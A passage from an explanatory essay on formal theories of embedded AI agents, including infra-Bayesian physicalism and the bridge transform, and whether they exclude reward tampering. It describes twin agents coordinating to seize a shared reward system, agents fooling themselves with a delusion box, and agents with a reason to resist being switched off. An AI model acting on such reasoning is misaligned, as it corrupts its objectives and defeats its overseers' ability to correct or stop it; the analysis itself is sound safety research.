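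The same reasoning could give agents a new reason to tamper. Suppose twin agents can take over a shared reward system only if both try at once. Each loses 1 by trying and gains 10 if they succeed. If an agent thinks its twin has a 5% chance of trying regardless of its own choice, it expects to lose 0.5 by trying, so it leaves the system alone. But an agent that is 90% sure its twin will make the same choice expects to gain 8 by trying, so it tries.

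The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* model themselves as part of the world, but reward is again part of what they observe, and they maximise its expected sum. The paper does not list an anti-tampering theorem among its core contributions. Its list of requirements for a theory of embedded intelligence also explicitly leaves out the possibility that the agent or the environment modifies the agent's policy.

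### Caring about what the world computes

Wyeth and Hutter set aside more radical theories, such as infra-Bayesian physicalism. In this theory, each hypothesis describes both the physical world and the results of computer programs, and a mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the world is running. An agent locates itself by finding where the world runs its program, rather than starting with input and output channels. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent works with sets of probability distributions and prepares for the worst of them, because it is too small to model the world exactly.

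As an example of the bridge transform, suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and a lamp would be red with a probability of 80% if the output were 0 and 30% if it were 1. The world then depends on the output, so something in the world must be running the program at least some of the time. Because the two probabilities differ by 50 percentage points, the bridge transform allows at most a 50% chance that the world is not running the program.

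The designer writes a loss function over which programs the world runs and what they output, and the agent tries to minimise it, so the theory does not need a reward signal. For an agent meant to make diamonds, the programs would be simulations of a physics in which the designer has defined "diamond". Changing a number in a reward register would not create diamonds, so it would not reduce the loss. But the theory also allows a loss function based on the agent's own observations, and an agent given one could reduce its loss by using a delusion box.

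The mathematics also limits an agent to preferences under which running more programs never increases its loss. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is therefore the worst outcome and an extra copy of itself is never a disadvantage. Such an agent has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, as does Ring and Orseau's agent that aims only to survive.

The theory's original results describe the properties of the bridge transform and show that, under certain conditions, the agent evaluates its policies just as a Cartesian agent would. None of them is an anti-tampering theorem. As in space-time embedding, the loss function is part of the formula for comparing programs, so nothing in the modelled world can edit it. The agent is also responsible only for choices that follow from genuine memories, on the grounds that it cannot learn without trusting its memory.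 It must also trust the computer it uses for its calculations.
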